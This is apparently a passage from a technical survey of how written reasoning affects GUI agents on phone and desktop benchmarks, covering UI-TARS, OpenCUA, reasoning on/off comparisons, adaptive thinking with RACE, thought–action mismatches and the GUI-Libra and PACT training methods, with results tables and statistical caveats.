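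When the 7-billion-parameter agent gave a single answer per step, thoughts slightly lowered its accuracy on all three familiar benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to false statements in the thoughts, such as references to elements not on the screen. On AndroidWorld, both the 7- and 72-billion-parameter agents did much better with thoughts.

This fits the result from *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that thoughts help most outside the environment an agent trained in. But AndroidWorld is also the only one of the tests that runs live apps, where a thought can help an agent recover from a mistake. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of thoughts on unfamiliar tasks from their benefit on live ones.

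The researchers also let the agent produce 16 or 64 answers for each step of the familiar benchmarks. With that many attempts, thoughts made the agent clearly more likely to produce a right answer, apparently because they led it to consider a wider range of actions. This is encouraging for further training, which can reward the good answers. It is less useful when the agent is doing real tasks, because it doesn't know which answer is right.

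### Reflection from imperfect demonstrations

UI-TARS learned about errors mainly from its own attempts. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a cheaper source, the mistakes people make while demonstrating tasks. Its dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks performed on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each. The demonstrators did not have to get every step right. The whole dataset cost about $32,000, including about 60 cents per task for the added reasoning.

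A recording tool captured the screen, mouse and keyboard. A single task could produce thousands of signals, so the researchers' software merged them into actions such as a click, a scroll or a typed phrase. It then paired each action with the screen the person saw when deciding to take it. For a click, it used a screenshot from before the mouse started moving, because one from the moment of the click would show the pointer already on the right button, and the model could learn to copy its position.

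The result is a series of state–action pairs, where the state is a screenshot. Training on the pairs alone worked badly: the agent completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. Wang and colleagues then added reasoning with three components, each running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

- The reflector compares the screens before and after each step and checks the action and the thought written for it. If the step was wrong or unnecessary, it explains why. If the step was right, it describes what changed.
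- The generator writes the thought for each step. It has the goal, the past actions, the earlier reflections, the screenshots and the recorded action. For mouse actions it also gets a red mark at the target and an enlarged image of the area.
- The summarizer rewrites vague task descriptions and scores each recording for quality and difficulty.

Suppose a demonstrator opens the wrong menu and then closes it. The reflector marks the first step as a mistake, so the agent trains only on closing the menu, with a thought that can include what went wrong and how to continue. This gives the agent an example of recovering from a mistake without anyone having to write the correction by hand.

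The generator knows the recorded action, so its thoughts can still be explanations after the fact. The reflector checks that the thought, the action and the screen agree, so it should catch a thought that describes the wrong button. But it does not check whether the same reasoning would have led to the right button without seeing the recorded action. UI-TARS at least attempts this through blind sampling.

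OpenCUA also differs from UI-TARS in what it keeps from earlier steps. Its history contains three screenshots and a short description of each past action, such as "Click on the Extensions option", but no earlier thoughts. The researchers found that including those thoughts slowed training and brought no benefit. They suspect that false statements in old thoughts distracted the agent. Without earlier thoughts, though, a plan made in the first step is lost by the second unless the agent works it out again. The designers try to compensate by having each new thought restate what matters from earlier steps.

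One recorded run shows how reasoning before each click can both mislead an agent and help it recover. The agent was asked to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. By its fourth step, it had reached the correct settings page and noted in its thought that this was exactly where it needed to be. But it overlooked the "Developer mode" switch, followed a link to Chrome's online store and clicked "Sign In", having reasoned that signing in was necessary. When the sign-in page appeared, it realised that a local extension might not need an account. It returned to the settings page and this time noticed the switch, which revealed the button it needed. The agent had sounded just as confident in its reasoning when it was going the wrong way.

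### How much the reasoning contributes

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the reasoning on OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, a small version of the agent, and on close variants of it. The table gives success rates on OSWorld. In the training comparisons, "short thoughts" follow the style of Aguvis, an earlier agent, and lack the reflections. The three formats are an action description alone, a thought with an action description, and a screen description followed by a thought and an action description.

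| What the researchers varied | Version | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts in the training data | Short | 11.5% |
| | Long, with reflection | 15.3% |
| Formats in the training data | Thought and action only | 13.1% |
| | All three formats | 18.5% |
| Format when the agent runs | Action only | 16.9% |
| | Thought and action | 18.5% |
| | Screen description, thought and action | 17.6% |

The first comparison is the best test of reflection, because both agents wrote thoughts and trained on the same number of recordings. The longer thoughts added 3.8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent got better at correcting its mistakes, though a success rate alone can't confirm that. The longer thoughts also contained more planning and more detail about the screen.

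The last comparison is closer to switching reasoning off. The agent lost only 1.6 points when it went straight to describing its action. That difference may be chance, since a later 7-billion-parameter version scored between 23.1% and 26.2% in three runs under identical settings. The training comparisons show larger differences, so the agent may have learned something from the thoughts in its training data that it could use without writing them out.

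Screen descriptions seem to do some harm when the agent runs. The researchers found that they often mentioned elements irrelevant to the task and could mislead the agent. Yet training on all three formats worked better than training on thoughts and actions alone. Descriptions can apparently help a model learn to connect a screen with an action, even if writing one at every step distracts it.

The agent trained on bare state–action pairs scored 4.4%, and the final recipe raised this to 18.5%. That recipe added reasoning, but it also changed how the model received its history and which other data it trained on. The more controlled comparisons suggest that reasoning accounts for only part of the rise.

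The largest version, OpenCUA-72B, scored 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a release of OSWorld with faulty tasks repaired. That was the best result for an open model at the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already reached 61.4%, and newer agents, including open ones, have since overtaken OpenCUA. Besides human demonstrations, the training data included 8,000 attempts by OpenAI's o3 model, working with a separate model for grounding.

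Wang and colleagues also found that the agent was still poor at detecting its own errors. It might insert text one character away from the right place and judge the edit correct, or keep repeating an ineffective action until it ran out of steps.

Later projects have put more emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which the agent writes its own thoughts as it attempts each task, so there are no recorded actions to explain after the fact. Wang, Lu and colleagues built 32,122 tasks with automatic checks for this kind of training in *CUA-Gym*. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CUA-Lite* that both reinforcement learning and training on recorded examples improve open models. But rewarding the final result does not guarantee good reasoning, because useless thoughts in a successful run are rewarded along with the useful ones.

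### Predicting the next screen

Thoughts can also include a prediction that the agent checks against the next screen. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InfiGUIAgent*, trained a phone agent with two billion parameters to do this at every step. The agent plans, chooses an action and writes down what it expects to happen. When the next screenshot arrives, it writes a reflection on whether the expectation came true before planning again. Before tapping the Contacts tab, for instance, it might predict a list of names with a button for adding a contact. If a permission request appears instead, the reflection should record the mismatch.

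Liu and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen2-VL-72B, to write the training text from existing recordings, including 2,000 examples from Android in the Zoo. The larger model was given the recorded action when it wrote the plan, so the plans have the same weakness as other thoughts written after the fact. But it was not given the next screen when it wrote the expectation. If it had been, it could have made every prediction correct, and the agent would have had little practice at dealing with a wrong one. In Android in the Zoo, by contrast, GPT-4V wrote the action result from the screens before and after the action. This gives the agent an accurate record of what happened but does not teach it to recognize an unexpected result.

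The recordings limit what this training can teach because they mostly show people taking sensible actions. Many of the mismatches therefore probably come from the larger model's bad guesses about the next screen rather than from wrong actions. An agent in use also has to recognise when a surprising screen means it pressed the wrong button.

InfiGUIAgent completed 9% of AndroidWorld tasks from plain screenshots, compared with 0% for the model it started from and 7% for ShowUI, another agent of the same size. It succeeded only on tasks the benchmark classes as easy. Liu and colleagues did not test a version without the expectations and reflections, so the improvement could equally have come from the rest of the training, which included about a million examples of reading screens, finding elements and other basic skills.

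## Phone agents with reasoning switched on and off

The experiments with UI-TARS and OpenCUA could not fully separate the effect of writing a thought from the effect of training on thoughts. Reasoning models offer another way to study the question, because they write a long chain-of-thought before each answer and some let the user switch it off. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?*, Zhang, Gao and Xu (2025) ran the same phone agents on the same tasks with reasoning on and off.

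The researchers compared commercial models with and without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a single model with a reasoning setting, which they limited to 1,024 tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were separate releases, so they may have differed in other ways too. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because the researchers recorded which tasks each mode completed as well as how many.

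One task was to change the spam filter for direct messages in Discord, a chat app. Gemini Thinking restated the task, described the screen, compared the visible buttons with the goal and chose the tab labelled "You". It then reviewed its choice before answering.

Some agents still gave a brief reason before acting when this reasoning was switched off. For AndroidWorld, the researchers used agent designs that come with the benchmark, which already prompt the model to give a brief reason before every action. The AndroidWorld test therefore compares a short thought alone with a short thought that follows much longer reasoning.

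### Results on three tests

ScreenSpot tests only grounding. The model gets a screenshot and an instruction and must locate the right element. Zhang and colleagues used the phone part of the test, about 500 instructions, and asked for the position in three formats: a box around the element in pixels, the same box in normalized coordinates (which do not depend on screen size), and the element's centre in normalized coordinates.

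| Answer format | Gemini | Gemini Thinking | Claude | Claude Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, normalized | 50.2% | 21.5% | 27.5% | 11.4% |
| Box, pixels | 14.9% | 13.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Centre, normalized | 53.0% | 23.3% | 6.4% | 15.0% |

Reasoning lowered Gemini's accuracy by as much as 29.7 points. It raised Claude's by 8.6 points in the centre format, but that gain is less impressive given that Claude without reasoning was right 27.5% of the time when asked for a normalized box. Changing the format alone shifted Claude's accuracy by almost 25 points, so the test partly measured how well each model could use a particular way of writing positions.

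AndroidControl is a static benchmark of recorded phone tasks. The researchers drew 500 test cases from it and gave two models the positions of the elements along with the screenshot, and grounding errors almost disappeared. They tried four prompts with each model, and in seven of the eight comparisons, reasoning changed accuracy by less than three points.

The exception was Claude with a prompt that gave only the instruction for the current step. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 63.8%, correcting 27 cases and spoiling five, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This is a little surprising, since a model that has been told the next step has hardly any planning to do. Perhaps reasoning helped it match the instruction to the screen.

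On AndroidWorld, where the agent operates live apps, switching reasoning on improved Claude's score in all three set-ups, by 6.3 points on average. Its best score rose from 55.2% to 64.7%, a record at the time. The gains came on easy and medium tasks, and reasoning made little difference on hard ones. Gemini did slightly worse with reasoning in every set-up.

### Counting the tasks

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so each task is worth 0.86 percentage points. The table below converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks. "Lost" tasks are ones the model completed only without reasoning, and "gained" tasks are ones it completed only with reasoning. M3A is the benchmark's agent for models that read images, and T3A is the text-only version.

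| Set-up | Completed without reasoning | Completed with reasoning | Lost | Gained | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, M3A, numbered screenshot | 64 | 75 | 1 | 12 | 0.3% |
| Claude, M3A, accessibility tree | 52 | 58 | 7 | 13 | 26% |
| Claude, T3A, accessibility tree | 63 | 68 | 6 | 11 | 33% |
| Gemini, M3A, numbered screenshot | 41 | 38 | 14 | 12 | 85% |
| Gemini, M3A, accessibility tree | 30 | 27 | 12 | 7 | 36% |
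| Gemini, T3A, accessibility tree | 46 | 42 | 14 | 11 | 69% |

Gemini's lost and gained tasks do not quite match its totals, apparently because one or two tasks are missing from the task-by-task figures.

The last column comes from a simple calculation. Tasks with the same result in both modes say nothing about which mode is better, so leave them out. If reasoning made no difference, each remaining task would be as likely to count for one mode as for the other, like a coin toss. For Claude with numbered screenshots, 13 tasks remain, and the probability of a split of 12 to 1 or worse, in either direction, is

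$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{13}{0} + \binom{13}{1}}{2^{13}} = \frac{28}{8192} \approx 0.0034.$$

With six set-ups to choose from, the probability of finding at least one split this uneven by chance is about 2%, so Claude's best result is probably a real improvement. The totals alone would not have shown this. If the 64 and 75 successes had come from two unrelated sets of 116 tasks, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

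The other five differences could easily be due to chance. Claude's three results all point the same way, but they come from the same tasks, so they are not independent evidence.

### Why the two modes fail on different tasks

With numbered screenshots, Gemini failed 14 tasks when it reasoned that it had solved without reasoning, and solved 12 that it had failed, so its total hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning affects results, but that its benefits and drawbacks roughly cancel out.

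This is convincing for ScreenSpot, where Gemini lost 36% of the items and gained 7% in one format. It is less convincing for AndroidWorld, because an agent can complete a task in one run and fail it in the next, even in the same mode. For example, the desktop agent in *OS-SYMPHONY* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), using GPT-5, completed 65.8% of OSWorld tasks in one run and 74.1% in at least one of two runs. A second attempt, with slightly more randomness in the model's answers, added about 8% of the tasks. Gemini's gains from reasoning were 6% to 10% of the AndroidWorld tasks, so ordinary variation could account for much of the difference between its two modes.

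To find out how reasoning did harm, Zhang and colleagues examined the cases where it turned a correct response into a wrong one. On ScreenSpot, almost all of these errors were wrong coordinates. On AndroidControl, they sorted all 67 of Claude's such errors by hand.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Claude chose a valid action that differed from the recorded one | 32 |
| The test showed only one screen, and Claude tried to go back and check an earlier one | 10 |
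| The instruction was unclear | 8 |
| Claude misunderstood the screen | 7 |
| Claude's reasoning was right but its answer did not match it | 6 |
| Other errors, such as wrong coordinates or an action that does not exist | 4 |

By this count, flaws in the benchmark caused 50 of the 67 losses. But the researchers sorted only the losses, and the same flaws may have caused some of the gains. If Claude chose a valid action without reasoning but got no credit, then chose the recorded action with reasoning, the change counts as a gain even though both actions were valid. Removing the 50 losses while keeping every gain would therefore make reasoning look better than it was.

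### Recorded steps and live tasks

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw a similar contrast between static and live tests while developing *GTA1*, a desktop agent that uses one model for planning and another for grounding. In a side experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on AndroidControl, once with thoughts and once without. The two versions did about equally well on AndroidControl's test cases. On AndroidWorld, the version with thoughts completed 44% of the tasks, while the version without them completed 39%.

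That difference is about six of the 116 tasks, and chance can't be ruled out without task-by-task results. The direction does match what Qin and colleagues found with UI-TARS, where thoughts slightly lowered accuracy on recorded steps but raised success in live apps.

Reasoning might help more on live tasks because of the prompt, according to the GTA1 researchers. On AndroidWorld, the model received the overall goal and its past steps as well as the current instruction, so it had more to reason about. Scoring might also contribute, since a live test does not penalize going back to check an earlier screen, whereas Claude lost ten cases on AndroidControl for doing this.

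Whether reasoning helps may also depend on how many attempts a model gets. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* reports an experiment in which small open models answered each of 3,438 recorded steps 512 times. The proportion of correct answers shows how reliable a model is at that step. Reasoning mostly helped at steps where the model was unreliable without it, and did harm where the model was already reliable. Overall, models did worse with reasoning when only one answer counted, but better when they were allowed eight answers and got credit if any was right.

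A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose a model without reasoning always gets step A right and always gets step B wrong. It scores 50%, however many times it tries. With reasoning, suppose that its chance of being right is 80% at A and 10% at B. With one try, it scores only 45%. With eight, its chances of at least one right answer are

$$1 - 0.2^8 \approx 1.00 \quad \text{at A}, \qquad 1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57 \quad \text{at B},$$

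and its average score is 78%.

An agent in a live app can often go back after a wrong tap, which gives it something like a second try. But it has to notice the mistake first, and it cannot take back a message it has sent. Extra errors at easy steps also add up over a long task. The researchers suggest that live testing favours reasoning, but their experiment used only recorded steps.

Reasoning does not help in every live test either. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models come in an Instruct version, which answers without long reasoning, and a Thinking version, which reasons first. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for both. Each cell below shows the Instruct score followed by the Thinking score.

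| Test | 30B model | 32B model | 235B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Pro (grounding) | 60.5 / 57.3 | 57.9 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 61.8 |
| OSWorld-G (grounding) | 61.0 / 59.6 | 65.1 / 64.0 | 66.7 / 68.3 |
| AndroidWorld (live phone) | 54.3 / 55.0 | 57.3 / 63.7 | 63.7 / 62.0 |
| OSWorld (live desktop) | 30.3 / 30.6 | 32.6 / 41.0 | 31.6 / 38.1 |
| WindowsAgentArena (live desktop) | 24.9 / 24.2 | 30.9 / 42.9 | 28.9 / 32.1 |

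On the grounding tests, the Thinking versions did no better overall. On the live tests, the 32B model gained between 6 and 12 points, while the 235B model gained on the desktop tests but not on phones. The 30B model, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, gained almost nothing on any of the live tests. A model may need a certain level of ability before long reasoning helps in live tasks.

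The score differences within these pairs reflect training as well as whether reasoning is switched on, because Alibaba trained the Thinking versions on examples with written reasoning and the Instruct versions on examples without it.

### Reasoning inside a larger desktop agent

Yang and colleagues put the same Qwen models into OS-SYMPHONY. In this system, a main model chooses each action, a separate grounding model finds the elements to click, and other parts review progress, look up tutorials and edit files. The researchers ran the agent on 361 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps and compared the results with scores for the models working alone.

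| Model | Alone, Instruct | Alone, Thinking | In OS-SYMPHONY, Instruct | In OS-SYMPHONY, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% | 39.1% |
| 32B | 32.6% | 41.0% | 46.9% | 50.2% |

In OS-SYMPHONY, the Thinking version completed about 19 more tasks than the Instruct version at 8B, and about 12 more at 32B. As with the AndroidWorld agents, the main model always writes a thought before its action, even in the Instruct version. The difference comes from longer reasoning and the training that goes with it.

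Yang and colleagues suggest that handing grounding to another model frees the main model to reason. That would explain why the 8B model gained from reasoning only inside OS-SYMPHONY, but not why the 32B model's advantage from reasoning fell from 8.4 points to 3.3 there. The researchers warn that the 32B Instruct model's standalone score may be unreliable, since it is lower than the 8B model's. Alternatively, OS-SYMPHONY's progress reviews may replace some of the reasoning that a Thinking model would do itself. With 361 tasks and this much variation between runs, neither gap is large enough to show which explanation is right.

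### What the reasoning costs

In the phone study, reasoning made Claude write between 3.11 and 14.78 times as many tokens, depending on the test and set-up. On ScreenSpot, its average output rose from 37.6 tokens to 238.5, but its accuracy improved in only one of the three formats. The total cost rises by a smaller factor, because in either mode the user also pays for a screenshot and other input at each step. With reasoning on, the user also has to wait at every step while the model writes the extra text.

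Some of that text may be unnecessary. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark passages in agents' records that it judged removable, such as a plan the agent had already written down or a description of an action it was about to take. Deleting such passages while the Kimi-K3 model was working removed 41% to 46% of its reasoning and left its success rate about the same. The tasks involved programming and calling software tools, not operating a GUI.

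The deletions did harm in one case, when the researchers removed marked passages from only the first turn of tool-use tasks and then let the agent continue. Success fell from 75.3% to 65.6%, with nine tasks getting worse and none better. Repetitive-looking text at the start of a task may still help the agent, perhaps because it sets out a plan that the agent uses later.

Deleting a passage also doesn't save the computation already used to write it. To save that computation, the agent has to decide beforehand whether to reason at all.

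### Choosing when to think

The experiment with repeated answers suggests that an agent should reason only at steps where it would otherwise be unreliable. An existing method, DART, tries to detect those steps: it drafts several actions without reasoning, then reasons only if the drafts disagree. Cheng and colleagues developed RACE, which instead trains the agent to decide for itself when to reason. It builds on their finding that one thought can support actions several turns later.

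RACE starts with a successful run that has a thought at every step, and works out which thoughts the agent could have done without. It does this by measuring how probable the model finds the actions in the run. For an action $a$ made up of $M$ tokens, in context $h$, the measure is the average log-probability per token:

$$\ell(a \mid h) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_m \mid h,\, a_{<m}),$$

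where $a_{<m}$ stands for the tokens of the action before token $m$.

The procedure always keeps the first thought. It then removes the second thought and measures $\ell$ again for the current action and every later one. If $\ell$ falls by more than 0.001 for any of them, the procedure restores the thought. Otherwise the thought stays out, and the procedure tests the third thought with the second already removed. The limit is strict, because a fall of 0.001 lowers each token's probability by only about 0.1% on average. In the earlier task of turning off comment emails, the thought "This page manages addresses, not which messages go out" would probably have to stay, because the click on Notifications depends on it.

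The check takes little compute because the model only scores recorded actions rather than generating new ones. Cheng and colleagues confirmed that the check is useful by showing that when $\ell$ had fallen only slightly, the model could usually still produce the original action by itself.

They first trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on runs shortened in this way. They then used reinforcement learning, applying the same check to each successful attempt. At steps where a thought had proved unnecessary, the training gave it no credit and taught the model to end its reasoning immediately. The table compares the result with the same model trained in the usual way, with all thoughts kept. Token counts are for the reasoning in one complete task.

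| Environment | Success, usual training | Success, RACE | Reasoning tokens, usual training | Reasoning tokens, RACE | Steps without a thought, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6% | 73.3% | 2,073 | 1,403 | 70% |
| WebShop | 52.0% | 53.4% | 2,702 | 535 | 56% |
| AppWorld | 65.3% | 65.1% | 3,545 | 1,900 | 52% |
| DeepSearch | 35.8% | 35.0% | 2,163 | 822 | 6% |

RACE cut reasoning by 32% to 80%, and success changed by less than 1.5 points in each environment. On DeepSearch the agent still wrote a thought at nearly every step, so the reduction there came mostly from shorter thoughts.

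Simpler methods had mixed results. Telling the untrained model that it could skip thoughts reduced its output on WebShop only from 2,713 to 2,426 tokens per task. DART reduced this to 1,791 with no training, and success rose slightly, from 15.6% to 18.2%. AdaptThink gives the model a small bonus during training for each thought it skips in a successful run. It beat RACE on AppWorld, with 68.7% success, but did worse in the other three environments.

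An agent can also learn to reason too little. In one variant of RACE, the researchers still taught the model to stop early but gave unnecessary thoughts the usual credit during reinforcement learning. On WebShop, its reasoning fell to 124 tokens per task and its success rate fell to 46.0%.

None of the four environments tests an agent on screenshots. WebShop, the closest to GUI work, is text-only. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments, AppWorld's agents operate apps by calling functions, and DeepSearch's agents answer questions using a search tool. The results therefore don't show whether an agent trained to skip thoughts would start reasoning again if, for example, a permission request unexpectedly covered the button it was about to press.

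## Whether the action follows the written reasoning

A person supervising an agent may approve its action based on its written thought. This works only if the agent then does what it wrote, which neither the ReAct shopping agent nor Claude always did. One experiment measured how common such mismatches are by comparing phone agents' thoughts and actions with recorded answers. Another measured how strongly a thought controls the next action by changing the thoughts and observing which actions follow.

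### Scoring the thought and the action separately

The phone experiment comes from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?* At step $n$ of a recorded task, let $a_n^*$ be the recorded action, $a_n$ the agent's action and $c_n$ its thought. A judging model reads the thought and works out the action it implies, written $f(c_n)$. The two scores are

$$\mathrm{EM}_n = \mathbf{1}[a_n = a_n^*], \qquad \mathrm{GTA}_n = \mathbf{1}[f(c_n) = a_n^*],$$

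where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. EM stands for exact match, the usual score on a static benchmark. GTA stands for ground-truth alignment, which applies the same test to the thought. Both require the right type of action and the right details, such as the text to type.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps with these results:

| | Action right | Action wrong |
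|---|---|---|
| **Thought right** | 60 | 15 |
| **Thought wrong** | 5 | 20 |

Exact match is 65% and ground-truth alignment is 75%. The execution gap is the share of steps with a right thought and a wrong action, here 15%. The reasoning gap is the share with a wrong thought and a right action, here 5%. The two averages differ by only 10 points, because the gaps partly cancel:

$$\mathrm{GTA} - \mathrm{EM} = \text{execution gap} - \text{reasoning gap}.$$

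But the thought and the action disagree on at least 20 steps. Scoring only the actions would give 35 errors, without showing that the agent had already written down the right action in 15 of them.

### The gaps in phone agents

Dong and colleagues tested six versions of three open phone agents on Android in the Zoo, AndroidControl and CAGUI, which consists of tasks in Chinese apps. Each cell below gives the execution gap, then the reasoning gap, as percentages of steps.

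| Agent | Android in the Zoo | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B, before DPO | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B, after DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

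In 14 of the 18 combinations, the execution gap was the larger of the two, so thoughts were right more often than actions. The four exceptions involve AgentCPM and the two older UI-TARS agents. Dong and colleagues suggest that these agents learned some actions directly from their training examples and chose them regardless of what they had just written.

In a comparison of UI-TARS agents with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl, both gaps shrank as model size grew. The largest agent reportedly still had an execution gap above 10%, but this seems inconsistent with the table, which lists about 9% for the 7-billion-parameter agents on the same dataset. The safer conclusion is that increasing model size reduced the execution gap but did not eliminate it.

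Strict matching also creates some gaps that would make no difference to a user. An agent looking for podcasts in the New York Times app wrote that it would tap the back arrow in the corner of the screen, but then pressed the phone's own back button, as in the recording. The step counts as a reasoning gap, though either button would probably have returned it to the previous screen.

### What the judge could see

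The judging model was AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the agents under test. It received each thought together with the current screen and recent history, because a thought such as "click the confirm button below" does not give the button's location. But a model with access to the screen may find the correct action even if the thought is vague or mistaken. The thought is then scored as correct although the judge inferred the action from the screen, which makes the execution gap look larger than it is.

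This matters most on CAGUI. AgentCPM chose the recorded action on 91% of its steps there when acting for itself, so it could often have guessed the answer as a judge. The other agents' execution gaps on CAGUI are also the largest in the table. A simple control would be to give the judge the screen with no thought, or with a thought from a different step, and count how often it still finds the recorded action. The paper reports no such test.

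To check the judge, two annotators each assessed 1,800 thoughts, 200 for each of three agents on each dataset. The researchers kept the 1,431 thoughts on which both annotators gave the same definite answer, and the judge agreed with the annotators on 86% of these. Agreement ranged from 77.4% for AgentCPM on Android in the Zoo to 93.8% for GUI-Owl-7B on AndroidControl.

The judge usually reads thoughts sensibly, but it is not accurate enough to measure the gaps precisely. For GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, it was wrong on 21% of the checked thoughts, and the reported execution gap is 21.8%. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but the paper does not report which direction was more common. The annotators had also seen the correct action, with the right place to click marked on the screenshot, so they too could have read it into an ambiguous thought.

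### GUI-Libra: more weight on the action

If agents often reason well and then act badly, training should give more weight to the action. Yang and colleagues did this in GUI-Libra after finding that small models located elements less accurately as their responses got longer. Ordinary training counts every token equally, so a 200-token thought can outweigh the few tokens that specify where to click.

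They first filtered the data, which consisted of 81,000 steps from existing recordings with thoughts added by another model. To remove steps where the thought and the action might not match, they had a model predict each action ten times and dropped the step if fewer than three predictions matched the recording. A larger model then drew a box around the element that the response named as its target, and they also dropped the step if the recorded click fell outside the box.

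The model trained on each remaining step with its thought and again without it, so that it also practised going straight to the action. The researchers then gave different weights to different parts of the response. Let $x$ be the context, $c$ the thought, $g$ the tokens giving a position on the screen, and $a$ the rest of the action, with $|c|$, $|g|$ and $|a|$ the number of tokens in each. Training reduces

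$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \alpha_a \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c) + \alpha_g \log \pi_\theta(g \mid x, c, a)}{|c| + \alpha_a |a| + \alpha_g |g|}.$$

Setting $\alpha_a = \alpha_g = 1$ gives ordinary training. Yang and colleagues used $\alpha_a = 2$ and $\alpha_g = 4$. For a response with 200 tokens of thought, 40 of action and 10 of position, these values raise the position's share of the total weight from $10/250 = 4\%$ to $40/320 = 12.5\%$.

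The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the recorded action. Another action may be just as valid, so they could also reduce the penalty for a mismatch, especially when few of the model's attempts at that step matched the recording. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model located the right element on ScreenSpot-v2, a grounding test.

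| Training | Without a thought | With a thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, always with thoughts | not reported | 79.0% |
| With and without thoughts | 85.6% | 81.4% |
| The same, with extra weight on actions | 86.8% | 83.4% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 89.3% |

Writing out thoughts hurt grounding until the models were trained with reinforcement learning. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 124 tokens per response even when told not to reason, so its responses with and without reasoning had become more alike. The 3-billion-parameter model gives a cleaner comparison. It wrote 59 tokens without reasoning, with 83.2% accuracy, and 206 tokens with reasoning, with 83.4% accuracy.

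Writing thoughts also helped the agent complete tasks. The 3-billion-parameter GUI-Libra agent completed 25.2% of AndroidWorld tasks with thoughts and 18.3% when tested without them. A version trained and tested without thoughts completed 12.2%. Compared with the full agent, removing thoughts only for the test lost about eight tasks, so chance may account for some of that difference, but removing them from training as well lost about fifteen.

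When 20,000 grounding exercises, which practise clicking the right place on the screen, were added to the reinforcement learning of two larger versions, their accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 rose by 2.3 and 4.1 points, but most of their scores for choosing the next step in a longer task fell.

Yang and colleagues did not measure the execution gap. Better grounding after a thought should reduce it, but an agent can also fail by taking a different kind of action from the one it planned.

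### PACT: keep the plan, repair the action

*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that failure directly. In one of its examples, an agent on a Pinterest screen wrote that it would tap the "+" button, then issued a command to launch the Pinterest app.

Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this badly because it gives the whole response one score. The agent makes several attempts at the same step, and each attempt's reward $R_i$ becomes an advantage, which measures how it compares with the others:

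$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

Suppose six of eight attempts tap the correct button and score 2.5 points each, while two launch the app instead and score 0.5. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation about 0.93, so the advantage is about 0.54 for each correct attempt and −1.62 for each wrong one. Training then makes every token in the wrong attempts less likely, including the sentence "I will tap the + button", even though that plan was correct.

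PACT changes the advantage for the tokens $t$ that state the plan:

$$\tilde A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \max(A_i, 0) & \text{if } t \text{ belongs to a correct plan that the action failed to carry out,} \\ A_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the plan's tokens get 0 instead of −1.62, while the action keeps its penalty. PACT also makes a copy of the response that keeps the thought but replaces the wrong action with the recorded one. Training then makes the recorded action more likely than the wrong one after that thought, much as DPO did for UI-TARS.

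Rewarding an agent just for agreement between its thought and action could teach it to rewrite its plan to fit a bad action. If the thought is wrong and the action is right, changing the action to match the thought would spoil it, so PACT leaves those steps to ordinary training. PACT applies only when a program can find a single, explicit plan in the last four sentences of the thought and check it against the recording. A plan to tap must include coordinates, so PACT doesn't protect many sound but less explicit plans.

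Cai and colleagues trained four versions of a 9-billion-parameter agent for phones and four for desktops, adding one part of the method at a time.

| Training | AndroidWorld (116 tasks) | OSWorld (369 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 70 (60.3%) | 151 (40.9%) |
| Repair after any wrong action | 71 (61.2%) | 152 (41.2%) |
| Repair only after a correct plan | 73 (62.9%) | 157 (42.5%) |
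| The same, plus protection of the plan (PACT) | 80 (69.0%) | 163 (44.2%) |

The order is the same on both tests, which is encouraging. But if the first and last rows came from unrelated runs of equally good agents, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six on AndroidWorld and more than one time in three on OSWorld. The paper doesn't give task-by-task results, which could show whether the gap is due to chance.

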